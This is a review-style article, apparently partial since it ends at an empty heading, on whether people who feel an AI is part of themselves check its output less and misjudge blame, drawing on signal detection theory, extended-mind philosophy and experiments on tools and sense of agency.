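# Does Treating AI as Part of Oneself Weaken Checking and Distort Blame?

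## What the question means and how it can be measured

Self-extension is the experience of an outside thing, such as a tool, a possession or a computer system, as part of oneself. Consumer researchers have used the idea since Belk argued in *Possessions and the Extended Self* (1988) that possessions contribute to people's identities as well as reflecting them. The idea has a new application in AI systems, which produce text, figures and code that people pass on under their own names. People who experience such a system as part of themselves might check its work less and misjudge who is responsible when that work is wrong. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists have each studied parts of this question, often using the same word for different things.

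Suppose an analyst asks an AI for a report on a company's debts. She rewrites the draft's opening, cuts a section, checks two figures against the company's accounts and signs the report. A third figure, which she did not check, gives the yearly interest bill as 4.1 million instead of 41 million. Her client relies on that figure and loses money.

### What the analyst may feel to be hers

The analyst may feel attached to the AI, to the draft it produced, or to the finished report, which is joint work. She may be attached to an AI she has used for a year but find today's draft alien, or regard the AI as a rented machine but be proud of the report. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one task done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. People felt that work was not theirs when they had only approved the AI's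 suggestions, and that it was theirs when they had led, iterated or rewritten. Some felt strong ownership of work they could not have done without AI. The survey was exploratory, so it does not establish how common each pattern is, but it suggests that the analyst's edits could make the report feel like hers whatever she feels about the AI.

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whether or not one legally owns it. Pierce, Dirks and Kostova, in *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, apply it to ideas and work outcomes as well as objects. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) lists control over a thing, intimate knowledge of it and investment of oneself in it as sources of the feeling. Psychological ownership is close to self-extension, and Pierce and his co-authors describe the owned object as becoming part of the "extended self". But the two differ,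 because the analyst can feel that the report is hers, as her desk is, without experiencing the AI as part of her own thinking. An experiment that measures only ownership therefore has to assume self-extension.

Yan, Filieri and colleagues (2024) developed a more direct measure in *Consumer's Self-Extension with Smart Technologies*, a questionnaire with physical, social, affective and cognitive dimensions. They showed that its scores predict outcomes such as satisfaction, stress and the intention to keep using a device, but those outcomes did not include catching the device's errors. *Me, My Self, and I(T)* introduced a related concept, "IT identity", which is the extent to which a person sees using a technology as integral to their sense of self. Only a minority of human–computer interaction research examines AI as an extension of the self. The review *AI-Mediated Self* (2026) counts 24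 cases in which AI represents or "clones" the self, compared with 88 in which it is a partner, 69 in which it is a tool outside the self and 54 in which it is a mirror.

Sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action and its effects. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, divides it into the experience of making a decision, of moving one's body and of bringing about an outcome. The analyst decided to commission the report and typed the edits, but her only part in producing the wrong figure was making the request. Experimenters either ask people how much control they felt or use an indirect measure, such as the tendency to perceive a shorter interval between a voluntary action and its effect. Kong points out that the two kinds of measure often don't correlate, and that the shortened interval may reflect causality or predictability instead of intention.

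The sense of agency is also distinct from the feeling that something is one's own. If a doctor lifts a patient's arm, the patient feels that the arm is hers but not that she raised it. Braun, Debener and colleagues (2018) conclude in *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* that the two experiences normally occur together but that each can occur alone. They use "ownership" to refer to body parts, feelings and thoughts, so findings about it may not apply to reports and code.

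Using an AI does not by itself produce any of these feelings, and it can weaken them. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, randomly gave students either ChatGPT or ordinary web search for three programming tasks. They measured ownership with a question about authorship, a four-item ownership scale and the percentage of the submitted code that students considered their own. In the 55 cases they analysed, students considered an average of 45% of the code their own with ChatGPT and 81% without it. Part of the gap may be accurate reporting, since students with ChatGPT could have it write more of the code.

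### Checking, complacency and overreliance

Vigilance means checking an AI's output for errors. Researchers measure it by how often people check and how many errors they catch. People who check often can still miss errors. For example, an analyst might open every source but misread a decimal point.

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little to notice its failures. The analyst shows it if she doesn't check the interest figure because the AI has always been right before. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of searching and judging for oneself. She shows it if she thinks the figure looks too small but keeps it because the AI supplied it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey traced both to how people allocate attention. Some writers use "automation bias" more broadly.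 The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers both acting on a system's wrong advice and overlooking problems it fails to flag.

Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust. Shaw and Nave's narrower term, "cognitive surrender", means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. How often people agree with an AI is a poor measure of overreliance, because people also agree when they would have reached the same answer alone. Some experimenters therefore collect an answer before showing the AI's advice, then count how often people switch. For numerical answers, they compute the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the AI's answer divided by the distance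 between the person's first answer and the AI's. Someone who first estimates 40, sees the AI's 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of advice of 0.75.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes a stricter count from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. The count includes only cases in which a person had the right answer and changed it to the system's wrong one. All these measures need a first answer from the person, which the analyst didn't have because the AI wrote first. For work like hers, it makes more sense to plant errors in the output and record which ones people flag.

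### Missing an error and declining to object

A reader may flag few errors because they are worse at telling wrong output from right, or because they notice the same warning signs but need more of them before objecting. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed separating these explanations with signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions made on uncertain evidence.

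The theory assumes that every output gives the reader some impression of being wrong, that wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, and that the reader flags an output when the impression passes a cutoff. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs flagged. The false alarm rate is the share of right outputs flagged. The function z converts each rate into a distance from the mean of a normal distribution, in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Two measures follow:

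d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that wrong and right outputs make. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means the reader is reluctant to object. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z-score, so analysts adjust such rates slightly before calculating d′ and c.

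Take three invented readers who each receive 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong and 80 right.

| Reader | Wrong outputs flagged (of 20) | Right outputs flagged (of 80) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 8 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 1.28 | 0.64 |

B and C miss the same number of errors, but for different reasons. B tells right outputs from wrong ones almost as well as A but is much more reluctant to object. If A adopted B's cutoff, A would catch only about 11 errors, so the cutoff accounts for most of the difference between them. C raises as many false alarms as A but catches fewer errors, so C is worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. C's c is higher than A's because C's two averages lie closer together, which moves the midpoint from which c is measured, not because C is more cautious about flagging right outputs.

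A and B each classify 88 of the 100 outputs correctly, so overall accuracy would hide the contrast between them. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar pattern in an experiment with 290 people. Participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but c was lower by 0.19 to 0.34 in the groups that received recommendations, so those participants needed less evidence before declaring a theme present. A hit in this experiment meant correctly detecting a theme, not catching an AI error, so the result supports the method but doesn't show whether people become reluctant to contradict an AI. The meaning of c's sign also depends on what participants are trying to detect. In *Beyond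 AI advice* (2026) they are trying to detect correct advice, so a negative c means a tendency to accept what the AI says.

Whether a reader is too reluctant to object depends on the stakes. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, give the formula for the best cutoff in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. The cutoff is a likelihood ratio. To object, the reader must have an impression that is at least that many times more probable if the output is wrong than if it is right. The best ratio equals the odds that an output is right, multiplied by what is at stake in handling a right output and divided by what is at stake in handling a wrong one. With 80 right outputs, 20 wrong ones and equal stakes, the best ratio is 4. The best c for A would then be about 0.65, so A objects too readily. If a wrong output matters four times as much,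 the best ratio falls to 1 and the best c to 0, and all three readers are too reluctant.

Skipped checks can distort both measures. Suppose a reader examines a random half of the outputs exactly as well as A and accepts the rest without checking them. She flags 8 wrong outputs and 4 right ones, which gives a d′ of 1.39 and a c of 0.95. She seems less able than A to tell wrong outputs from right ones and more reluctant to flag them, but she only checked fewer outputs. An experiment on vigilance therefore has to record which outputs people opened and for how long, as well as what they flagged. The outputs also have to contain cues to their errors. The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates the availability of these cues from the overseer's ability to notice them, which is limited by attention, motivation and training.

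### Causing an error and deserving blame

Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, while moral responsibility means deserving credit or blame for it. The analyst contributed to her client's loss by signing the report, and the AI's output also contributed. How much blame she deserves depends on other facts, such as whether she had the accounts available and whether checking them was her job.

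How guilty people feel can also differ from how much responsibility they accept. In *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026), a study of AI that suggests questions during interviews, one participant accepted responsibility for any suggested question he chose to ask, but expected to feel "less guilty" if it backfired. Asking him only about responsibility would have given the opposite impression from asking him only about guilt.

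To call blame misplaced, researchers need a standard for where it belongs. For causal responsibility, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) offers one by distinguishing the responsibility a model predicts from the responsibility measured in a person's behaviour and the responsibility the person feels. The model calculates the human's part in joint decisions from the sensitivity (d′) of the human and of the automated system, among other quantities. Calculations like this do not settle moral responsibility, so experimenters need another standard for it, such as the judgement of informed outsiders. To measure self-serving attribution, they also need to study both successes and failures, because it is the difference between how much responsibility people take for each.

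### The causal chain and a direct test

The suspicion about self-extension amounts to a chain of causes:

AI use → self-extension → less checking → missed errors → misplaced blame

Each step may fail to lead to the next. Using AI may leave people feeling that the work is not theirs, as it did with Bergh and Vassar's students. People may also check something more carefully when they regard it as part of themselves. Other causes can also produce the later steps without the earlier ones. The analyst may have left the third figure unchecked because she was in a hurry, or because she had good reason to trust the AI. A good record might even make an AI feel like part of her and also give her a sound reason to check it less. Self-extension and reduced checking would then occur together without one causing the other.

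A direct test would give all participants the same AI, draft, planted errors and amount of time, and would randomly vary only how much they experience the AI as part of themselves. In *Is it Me?*, Zhang, Villa and El Ali (2026) describe one possible way to vary this. Their virtual-reality prototype rewords what a user says and speaks the new version through the user's avatar, in either a clone of the user's voice or a robotic one, so the voice can change while the words stay the same. They plan to ask users about agency and authorship, but have not yet reported results. Researchers could also have users write longer instructions, since *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports that longer prompts went with more psychological ownership of AI-written stories. But longer instructions can also change the story and teach the writer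 more about it, and that knowledge could affect how many errors she spots.

The experimenters would measure self-extension, ownership, agency and trust separately, and record every source participants opened and every output they flagged. Another group would review the same draft as a stranger's work, providing a baseline for independent review. Independent review means checking by someone who neither produced the work nor regards it as their own. Finally, participants would learn whether the report had succeeded or failed, and would rate contribution and blame separately for themselves and for the AI.

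Even then, a statistical link through self-extension would not establish the whole causal chain. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), which compared goals written by people with goals written by an AI, has a similar limitation. Psychological ownership accounted for 32% of the effect of authorship on whether people acted on their goals two weeks later. The experimenters controlled who wrote the goals but not how much ownership each person felt, and people who felt more ownership may have differed in other ways. For the analyst's case, a second experiment could require half the participants to check every figure. If self-extension increased missed errors only among participants who were free to skip checks, reduced checking would be the likely explanation.

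## Theoretical reasons to expect less checking, or more

The idea that people check a technology less once it becomes part of them comes mainly from philosophy. Some philosophers have asked which objects count as parts of a mind, and others have described what it is like to use a tool well. Most of this work predates ChatGPT and wasn't meant to predict how many errors a reader would catch.

### Automatic endorsement

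In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that thinking can take place partly outside the head. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook, finds that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Inga, whose memory is healthy, remembers the address. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

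A notebook must meet certain conditions to count as part of someone's mind. Otto rarely acts without consulting his when it is relevant, can easily get at its contents, and automatically endorses what he reads there. He also consciously endorsed each entry in the past, which is why he wrote it down. Clark and Chalmers consider the first three features crucial, but think it is debatable whether past endorsement is required.

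Automatic endorsement is the feature that bears on checking, because a person who automatically endorses an entry does not ask whether it is true. Clark and Chalmers imagine a double of Otto who once wrote "51st Street" by mistake and so walks there. If the analyst relied on her AI in the same way, she would accept its figure of 4.1 million for the yearly interest bill as readily as her own memory of a phone number.

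This does not show that self-extension reduces checking. Clark and Chalmers treat Otto's automatic endorsement of what is in his notebook as one of the things that make it part of his mind, not as a result of its being so. On their account, someone who checks everything an AI produces has not extended her mind into it, so the link between extension and less checking is partly true by definition. They were also writing about what a mind consists of, whereas self-extension is an experience. Otto's notebook could be part of his mind without feeling that way to him, and the analyst could feel that an AI is part of her and still check its figures.

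An AI that writes reports also fits the example poorly. Otto approved every entry in his notebook, but the analyst had never seen the interest figure before the AI produced it. Her position is closer to Otto's if someone else had altered his notebook, and Clark and Chalmers leave open whether he would believe the new entries. They expected that the internet would not meet their conditions for most people, except perhaps those who are unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them.

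### Tools that drop out of attention

A more direct reason to expect less checking comes from descriptions of skilled tool use. In 1927 Martin Heidegger described a carpenter who is aware of the hammering but not of the hammer when the work is going well. In 1945 Maurice Merleau-Ponty described a blind person who feels the world at the end of a cane without noticing the cane. Wheeler (2018), in *The reappearing tool*, calls a tool transparent when its user doesn't notice it in this way. In most writing about AI, a transparent system is instead one whose workings people can understand. A tool can be transparent in Wheeler's sense even if its user has no idea how it works.

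Transparency could lead to missed errors by shifting the analyst's attention. With practice, she needs less thought to use the AI and focuses on whether the company can pay its debts. She then reads the interest figure as a fact about the company, not as something an AI produced. She may know that the AI sometimes misplaces decimal points, but she doesn't recall this because she isn't thinking about the AI, so nothing prompts her to open the accounts. A carpenter notices a hammer when it breaks, but a wrong figure in a fluent sentence is easy to read past. On this account, the analyst could still tell right figures from wrong ones if she examined them, but she examines fewer.

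Wheeler is concerned about neural networks that classify things differently from people. In one experiment he cites, Szegedy and colleagues trained a network to recognise cars, then altered the images so slightly that people could not see the difference, but the network no longer classified them as cars. Wheeler imagines a similar network in a wearable display that labels situations for its user. Its odd classifications could guide her behaviour without her noticing until it was too late to correct them. He recommends that designers make such systems attract some attention, as road signs and spoken directions do, so that users can compare the systems' classifications with their own judgement.

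It is uncertain how far this argument applies to chatbots. Wheeler thought people would be much more likely to notice a device they talk to than information projected into their field of view. The analyst typed a request and received a draft, so the AI's involvement was hard to overlook at that point. But once she has pasted the draft into her report and begun editing, nothing on the page shows which sentences came from the AI, so the argument seems to fit pasted text better than the conversation that produced it. Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty were also describing experience, and laboratory tests are needed to establish where a tool user's attention goes.

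Philosophers also disagree about whether a tool must be transparent to become part of the mind. Wheeler explores the view that it must, in which case following his design advice would prevent extension. Smart, Andrada and Clowes reject that view in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*. If they are right, an AI could become part of someone's mind while the person still noticed it, and extension alone would be no reason to expect inattention.

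### Monitoring without inspection

In *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, Clark (2015) noticed a difficulty in his own position. The more carefully Otto examines whether his notebook is reliable, the more it looks like a piece of external equipment. But if he never considers its reliability, some virtue epistemologists would deny that he knows what he reads in it, because they hold that knowledge has to come from a person's own cognitive abilities.

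One of them, Duncan Pritchard, gives the example of a man who reads the temperature from a broken thermometer while a hidden helper adjusts the room's temperature to match the reading. His beliefs are always true, but he doesn't know the temperature, because his abilities don't explain why his beliefs are true. Pritchard therefore holds that a source gives a person knowledge only if it is integrated with the rest of her thinking. For a newly acquired device, this means at least that she would respond if its output conflicted with her other information. Palermos sets a similar condition in *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration*, and neither philosopher requires constant checking. Palermos allows people to trust an integrated source without being able to give reasons for trusting it, provided they would notice and respond if something went wrong.

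The user would then monitor an integrated AI in a kind of background way. Suppose the analyst knows that the company owes 800 million. Interest of 4.1 million implies a rate of about 0.5%, which should strike her as too low. Clark describes the same reaction in someone whose calculator gives an answer far from a rough estimate. But if the AI had given 38 million instead of the correct 41 million, the implied rate would be a plausible 4.75%. Background monitoring can catch errors that conflict with what the user already knows, but the analyst has to open the accounts to catch the others.

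Clark argues that much of this monitoring is unconscious. On the theory he favours, the brain continually estimates how reliable each source is in the current context and weights it accordingly. He imagines a woman whose thermometer is wrong only on Wednesdays. She gradually stops attending to it on Wednesdays, without realising that she distrusts it. But such learning depends on feedback, and the analyst may not discover that a figure was wrong until months later, if ever.

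Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, use similar ideas to answer Wheeler. They imagine an earpiece that names nearby objects for blind users. If it often failed to mention doors, users would keep walking into them and have to pay constant attention, so the device would be unlikely to become transparent. A user might still learn not to infer anything from its silence and to rely only on what it names, and could then use it without thinking about it. Users can also start to notice a transparent device again. A user who knows there is a table in her kitchen will notice if the earpiece doesn't mention it. Naeem and Hauser concede that people have more trouble with rare or apparently random failures, such as one missed table in every hundred. An AI that usually gets company accounts right poses this harder problem, and its users don't get the physical feedback of walking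 into a missed object.

Pritchard and Palermos are also setting conditions for knowledge, not predicting behaviour. If the analyst overlooks an interest rate of 0.5%, Palermos can conclude that she had not properly integrated the AI. Her mistake would not count against his account, but her client would still lose money. Clark has since turned to what users should do deliberately. According to a podcast summary, his *Extending minds with generative AI* (2025) calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", which involves learning when to trust such systems.

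### Ownership and care

Ownership theory gives a reason to expect more checking. Pierce and his co-authors predict that people will take care of what they feel is theirs and feel responsible for it. If the analyst regards the report as hers, she should regard its errors as hers too, which gives her more motive to check the third figure than someone reviewing a report for a colleague would have.

Whether a sense of ownership leads to more or less checking depends on what the person feels she owns. If she uses AI to help write a report and cares about the report, she has a reason to verify what the AI contributed. If she cares about the AI, she might refine its instructions or defend it to colleagues, and neither involves checking its work against the sources. Even people who care about the report may protect it by dismissing critics instead of looking for faults. And because people come to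 feel ownership partly by working on a thing, owners may catch more errors simply because they have read the text more closely.

### Modelling AI as part of the self

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers, who have treated AI as a tool or a social agent, should model it as part of the self. In their view, AI systems now take part in human thinking by directing attention, framing choices and combining evidence, and users absorb an AI's preferences and patterns of reasoning into their understanding of themselves. Personalisation deepens this integration, because a system that adapts to one person over time becomes closely tied to how that person thinks. Some of the influence comes before conscious thought, such as when a recommendation system selects what someone will see. Gutoreva and her co-authors argue that conventional oversight cannot reach this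 early influence.

They conclude that making AI safe requires designing the human and the AI as one system in which each constrains the other, which they call "cognitive co-regulation". People would keep responsibility for goals and value judgements. The AI would show where its information came from, communicate uncertainty, let users compare sources and prompt them to verify when the stakes are high. They see delegation without such a structure as the danger, not integration itself. The failure modes they name include misattribution, cognitive surrender and dependence on AI as an oracle, and they warn that it becomes hard to tell who is responsible for errors.

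Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that the framework and its accompanying model of joint human–AI thinking "have not been directly validated". They write that the framework describes but does not explain without experiments that isolate the processes involved. They also acknowledge that integration may depend on sustained use, the type of task or the individual, and that ideas about the boundary between self and other may not suit cultures that understand the self through relationships.

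Measurement is another problem. One proposed index is the mutual information between a person's decisions and the AI's, which measures how much one series of decisions reveals about the other. It would be high if the analyst had absorbed the AI's way of thinking, but also if she merely obeyed the AI or if both were usually right.

The framework also combines treating an AI as an oracle with treating it as part of oneself, and the two could affect checking differently. People consult an oracle because they believe it knows things they do not, whereas they don't normally consult their own memory as an expert. A user who defers to an AI as an oracle may therefore be treating it as quite separate from herself.

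### Trust in an authority and saving effort

People may check AI output less for reasons unrelated to the self. *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people often treat fluent AI output as authoritative knowledge. Gutoreva and her co-authors describe how this can happen when people move from search engines to chatbots. A search engine returns a list of sources, which encourages comparison, while a chatbot returns one synthesised answer. The user always has an explanation to read and may feel she understands the subject, but she has lost the means of checking the answer. She may accept it as a patient accepts a doctor's diagnosis, without feeling that the doctor is part of her. Shaw and Nave treat AI as a third cognitive system alongside intuition and deliberation.

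People may also want to save effort. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which Louise David and colleagues found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. Clark told New Scientist that "offloading begets offloading", meaning that people who hand over mental work may go on to hand over more.

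Someone with no attachment to the AI could still have reason to skip checks. Suppose the analyst thinks that 1 figure in 100 is wrong, and that an error would be as bad for her as 300 minutes of extra work. If checking always reveals an error, checking one figure saves her 3 minutes on average. Opening the accounts to check it takes 10 minutes, so she skips the check. Her client, who could lose far more from an error, would want her to check. Her decision depends on her estimate of the AI's accuracy, the time a check takes and how much of the loss falls on her.

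### Where the predictions differ

All these explanations are consistent with an analyst leaving the third figure unchecked. Researchers can distinguish between them by changing how the AI appears to its users. They could make it more personal by having it write in the user's style or refer to her past work, or more visibly separate by giving it its own name or marking every sentence it wrote. The predictions below assume that the AI's accuracy stays the same.

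| Explanation | If the AI is more personal | If the AI is more visibly separate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool transparency | Less checking, because users notice the AI less | More checking |
| Background monitoring | Fewer deliberate checks, but users still catch errors that conflict with what they know | More deliberate checks, mainly helping with errors that conflict with nothing they know |
| Ownership of the output | More checking, if the output feels more like the user's own | Less checking, if it feels less like the user's own |
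| Trust in an authority | Less checking only if the AI seems more expert | Less checking if the AI seems expert, more if it seems fallible |
| Saving effort | No change, unless checks become easier or seem less necessary | No change, with the same exception |

The assumption about accuracy matters because personalisation in practice often changes how accurate a system is. A system that has read the analyst's previous reports may make fewer mistakes about the companies she covers, which would give her a good reason to check less. Experimenters could avoid this problem by varying only how the AI is presented, but they would also have to measure how expert it seems to users, who may infer that a system familiar with their work knows more about it.

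Marking the AI's sentences is a useful test because each explanation gives a different reason why it might work. If inattention is the problem, a plain mark should increase checking by reminding users of the source. If deference is the problem, the effect should depend on how the mark describes the source, so users should check sentences labelled as a "senior analyst's" less than identical ones labelled as a "trainee's". If effort is the problem, neither label should change checking much, but a link that opens the accounts at the right page should increase it. More than one explanation can be true at once, so an experiment would need to vary the mark, the description and the link independently.

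Wheeler's advice carries a risk for the same reason. One of the alternatives to transparency he discusses is an interface that presents the technology as another intelligence that users talk with. This should increase checking among people who had stopped noticing the AI, but a more distinct and articulate adviser could further reduce checking among people who already defer to it.

The explanations also differ on blame. Wheeler reasons that if an AI is part of someone's mind, its classifications become some of her unconscious beliefs, and presumably matter to moral judgments of her in the same way as the rest. An analyst who experienced the AI this way should regard the wrong figure as her own mistake. Ownership of the report should have a similar effect. An analyst who deferred to the AI as an authority could blame the AI instead, as a patient might blame a doctor. Self-extension could therefore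 lead people to take too much blame for an AI's errors, while deference would lead them to take too little.

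## Experiments on tools, the body and the sense of agency

Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty described skilled tool use from experience. Neuroscientists and psychologists have since studied it in the laboratory. Some have found evidence of tool embodiment, in which a user's perception or movement changes as if the tool were part of the body. Others have studied the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an effect oneself, by putting a computer between a person's action and its effect. Few of these experiments measure whether users miss errors made by the tool or computer.

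### Rakes, grabbers and rubber hands

Iriki, Tanaka and Iwamura (1996), in *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones*, trained macaques to pull in food with a rake and recorded from single brain cells. The cells responded when something touched the monkey's hand and when the monkey saw something near the hand. After a few minutes of raking, they also responded to objects near the rake. When the monkey held the rake without using it, the cells stopped responding to objects near the rake and responded again only to those near the hand or touching it.

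Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues reported a comparable effect in people in *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema* (2009). After picking up objects with a long mechanical grabber, participants reached with their bare hands as though their arms had grown longer. They also judged touches on the elbow and middle finger to be farther apart than before. Researchers disagree about how to interpret such effects. In *Does tool use extend peripersonal space?* (2012), Holmes reanalysed several human experiments and concluded that tools do not literally extend the space the brain treats as near the hand. People may simply pay more attention to the working end of the tool.

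In the rubber hand illusion, people feel that a fake hand is their own. In *Rubber hands 'feel' touch that eyes see*, Botvinick and Cohen (1998) hid each participant's left hand behind a screen, placed a rubber hand in view, and stroked both with paintbrushes at the same time. Participants reported feeling the touch where they saw the rubber hand, and many felt that the rubber hand was theirs. With their eyes closed, they judged their real hand to be closer to the rubber one than it was. The illusion was weaker when the brushes stroked the two hands at different times.

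These experiments suggest that a few minutes of closely matched sight, touch and movement can change how people perceive their bodies. They do not test whether people trust a thing more once they perceive it as part of their body. A rubber hand produces no output to check, and anyone using a rake can see whether it has caught the food.

### A faulty mouse

*A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand* (Dotov, Nie and Chemero, 2010) tested Heidegger's idea that people stop noticing a tool while it works and notice it again when it fails. Players used a computer mouse to control a pointer. A target dot fled from the pointer, and players had to keep the dot near the centre of the screen while counting backwards aloud by threes. About halfway through each one-minute trial, the pointer jumped around its proper position for a few seconds, then worked normally again.

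In the first experiment, the researchers tracked six students' hand movements and measured whether fluctuations in a movement were related to fluctuations much earlier in the trial. A score of 0.5 means they were unrelated, and higher scores mean a lasting relation. Scores were clearly above 0.5 while the mouse worked, fell almost to 0.5 during the disturbance and then recovered. Dotov and colleagues interpret the higher scores as a sign that hand and mouse had been operating as a single system. But several independent processes can together produce a similar pattern, so the scores don't establish that the mouse had become part of the user.

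In the second experiment, the nine players in the analysis counted more slowly while the pointer was jumping, then returned to their earlier speed. The researchers infer that the mouse had begun to take up attention, but acknowledge that they measured attention only indirectly. A jumping pointer also makes the game harder, so players could have counted more slowly because they were concentrating on the target, without thinking about the mouse.

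If the researchers' interpretation is right, players who had stopped noticing a tool noticed it again within seconds of its failing. This is evidence against the idea that people overlook every fault in a tool they have stopped noticing. But the jumping pointer interfered directly with what the players were trying to do, whereas a misplaced decimal point does not stop the analyst from editing the next sentence.

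### Typing errors inserted by a computer

The closest laboratory example of people mistaking a machine's contribution for their own comes from typing. In *Cognitive illusions of authorship reveal hierarchical error detection in skilled typists* (2010), Logan and Crump secretly changed what typists saw on the screen, inserting errors into some correctly typed words and correcting some of the typists' mistakes.

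The researchers asked typists about their errors and recorded the timing of their keystrokes. Skilled typists tend to slow down briefly after pressing a wrong key, so the timing gives evidence of error detection that does not depend on their reports.

| What the typist typed | What the screen showed | What typists tended to report | Typing speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | Correct word | They had typed it correctly | No slowing |
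| Error | Error | They had made an error | Slower |
| Correct word | Error inserted by the program | They had made an error | No slowing |
| Error | Word corrected by the program | They had typed it correctly | Slower |

Logan and Crump had typists use a program that inserted errors into some words and corrected the typists' own errors in others. The typists' reports followed what was on the screen, so they accepted blame for the inserted errors and took credit for the corrected words. Their typing speed, however, depended on the keys they had pressed, whatever the screen showed. Logan and Crump conclude that typists detect errors through two processes, one that checks whether the right word has appeared on the screen and another that monitors the keystrokes.

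This experiment tested whom typists held responsible for errors and corrections, rather than how well they checked for errors. The typists noticed the inserted errors and were wrong only about who had made them. When the program corrected a word, no error remained on the screen for them to miss. They also knew which word should have appeared, whereas the analyst could not tell whether 4.1 million was the right interest figure without opening the accounts or working out the implied interest rate.

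Logan and Crump did not measure self-extension either, and typists could misattribute errors without it. Suppose a typist gets 50 words in every 1,000 wrong and believes that the computer garbles only 1 in 1,000. When she sees a wrong word, she should think the mistake is about 50 times more likely to be hers. If she doesn't suspect the program, she can reason sensibly from what she knows about keyboards and still blame herself wrongly. The analyst knows that an AI wrote her draft, so the AI is an obvious alternative to blame, at least while she remembers which parts it wrote.

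### Automation and the sense of agency

Many experiments on agency rely on intentional binding, the apparent shortening of the time between an action and its effect. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) reported it in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*. People watched a rotating clock hand and reported where it was when they pressed a key or heard a tone. When the keypress caused the tone a quarter of a second later, they perceived the press as later than it was and the tone as earlier. When magnetic stimulation of the brain made the finger twitch involuntarily, the twitch and the tone seemed farther apart.

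Other experimenters ask people to estimate the interval directly. If someone estimates a 400-millisecond interval at 340 milliseconds when she presses a key and 390 when she only watches, the 50-millisecond difference is the binding effect.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used interval estimates to study automation. Thirteen people with no expertise in flying supervised a simulated aircraft, which had to change course when another aircraft got in its way. The system always detected the conflict. In the least automated version, participants chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. In the more automated versions, the system took over the choice, then the setting, and finally the button press, leaving participants only to watch. A message reported success or failure after 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25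 seconds.

Participants perceived this delay as longer with each increase in automation, and they also reported a weaker sense of having caused the manoeuvre. The effect on perceived time appeared at the two longer delays but not at 0.75 seconds. In the fully automated version, participants did not press a button themselves, so they judged the interval from a light and a sound, which makes that comparison less exact.

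Participants who felt less involved were right, because the system was doing more of the work. Automation made the outcome feel less like their own, which is the opposite of what self-extension should do. Berberian and colleagues did not test whether a weaker sense of agency affected how well people caught the system's mistakes, and they left the relationship between agency and performance for later research.

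*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) distinguishes the feeling of agency from the considered judgement that one caused something. Participants instructed a computer to move a game character left or right to win points. In one condition, they chose the direction by pressing an arrow key. In the other, they pressed the spacebar and the computer chose at random. In both conditions, a synthetic voice announced the direction before the character moved.

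The 47 people in the analysis showed binding between their keypress and the computer's voice, but not between the voice and the character's movement. Choosing the direction did not significantly change their time estimates, but it did affect whether they said they had caused the movement. People who had chosen the direction mostly said that they had, while those who had pressed the spacebar mostly said that they had not, even when the character won points.

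The finding of no binding for the movement is less certain than the difference in judgement. The researchers adjusted each estimate for the true length of the interval, using the average relationship between the two across all the data. The adjusted errors average about zero overall, so above-average binding for one interval means below-average binding for the other. Didion and colleagues report a similar pattern in unadjusted errors only for an earlier experiment, in which a plain square moved around the screen. The comparison is also uneven because only the first interval began with the participant's own action.

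The computer in this experiment followed a simple script and made no decisions about content. Even so, the result suggests that the analyst could judge that she caused an AI's report even if she did not feel in control while the AI was writing it. She would have more reason to think so if she had specified the companies, the years and the conclusion she wanted than if she had only asked for "a report on debt".

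### Does binding measure agency?

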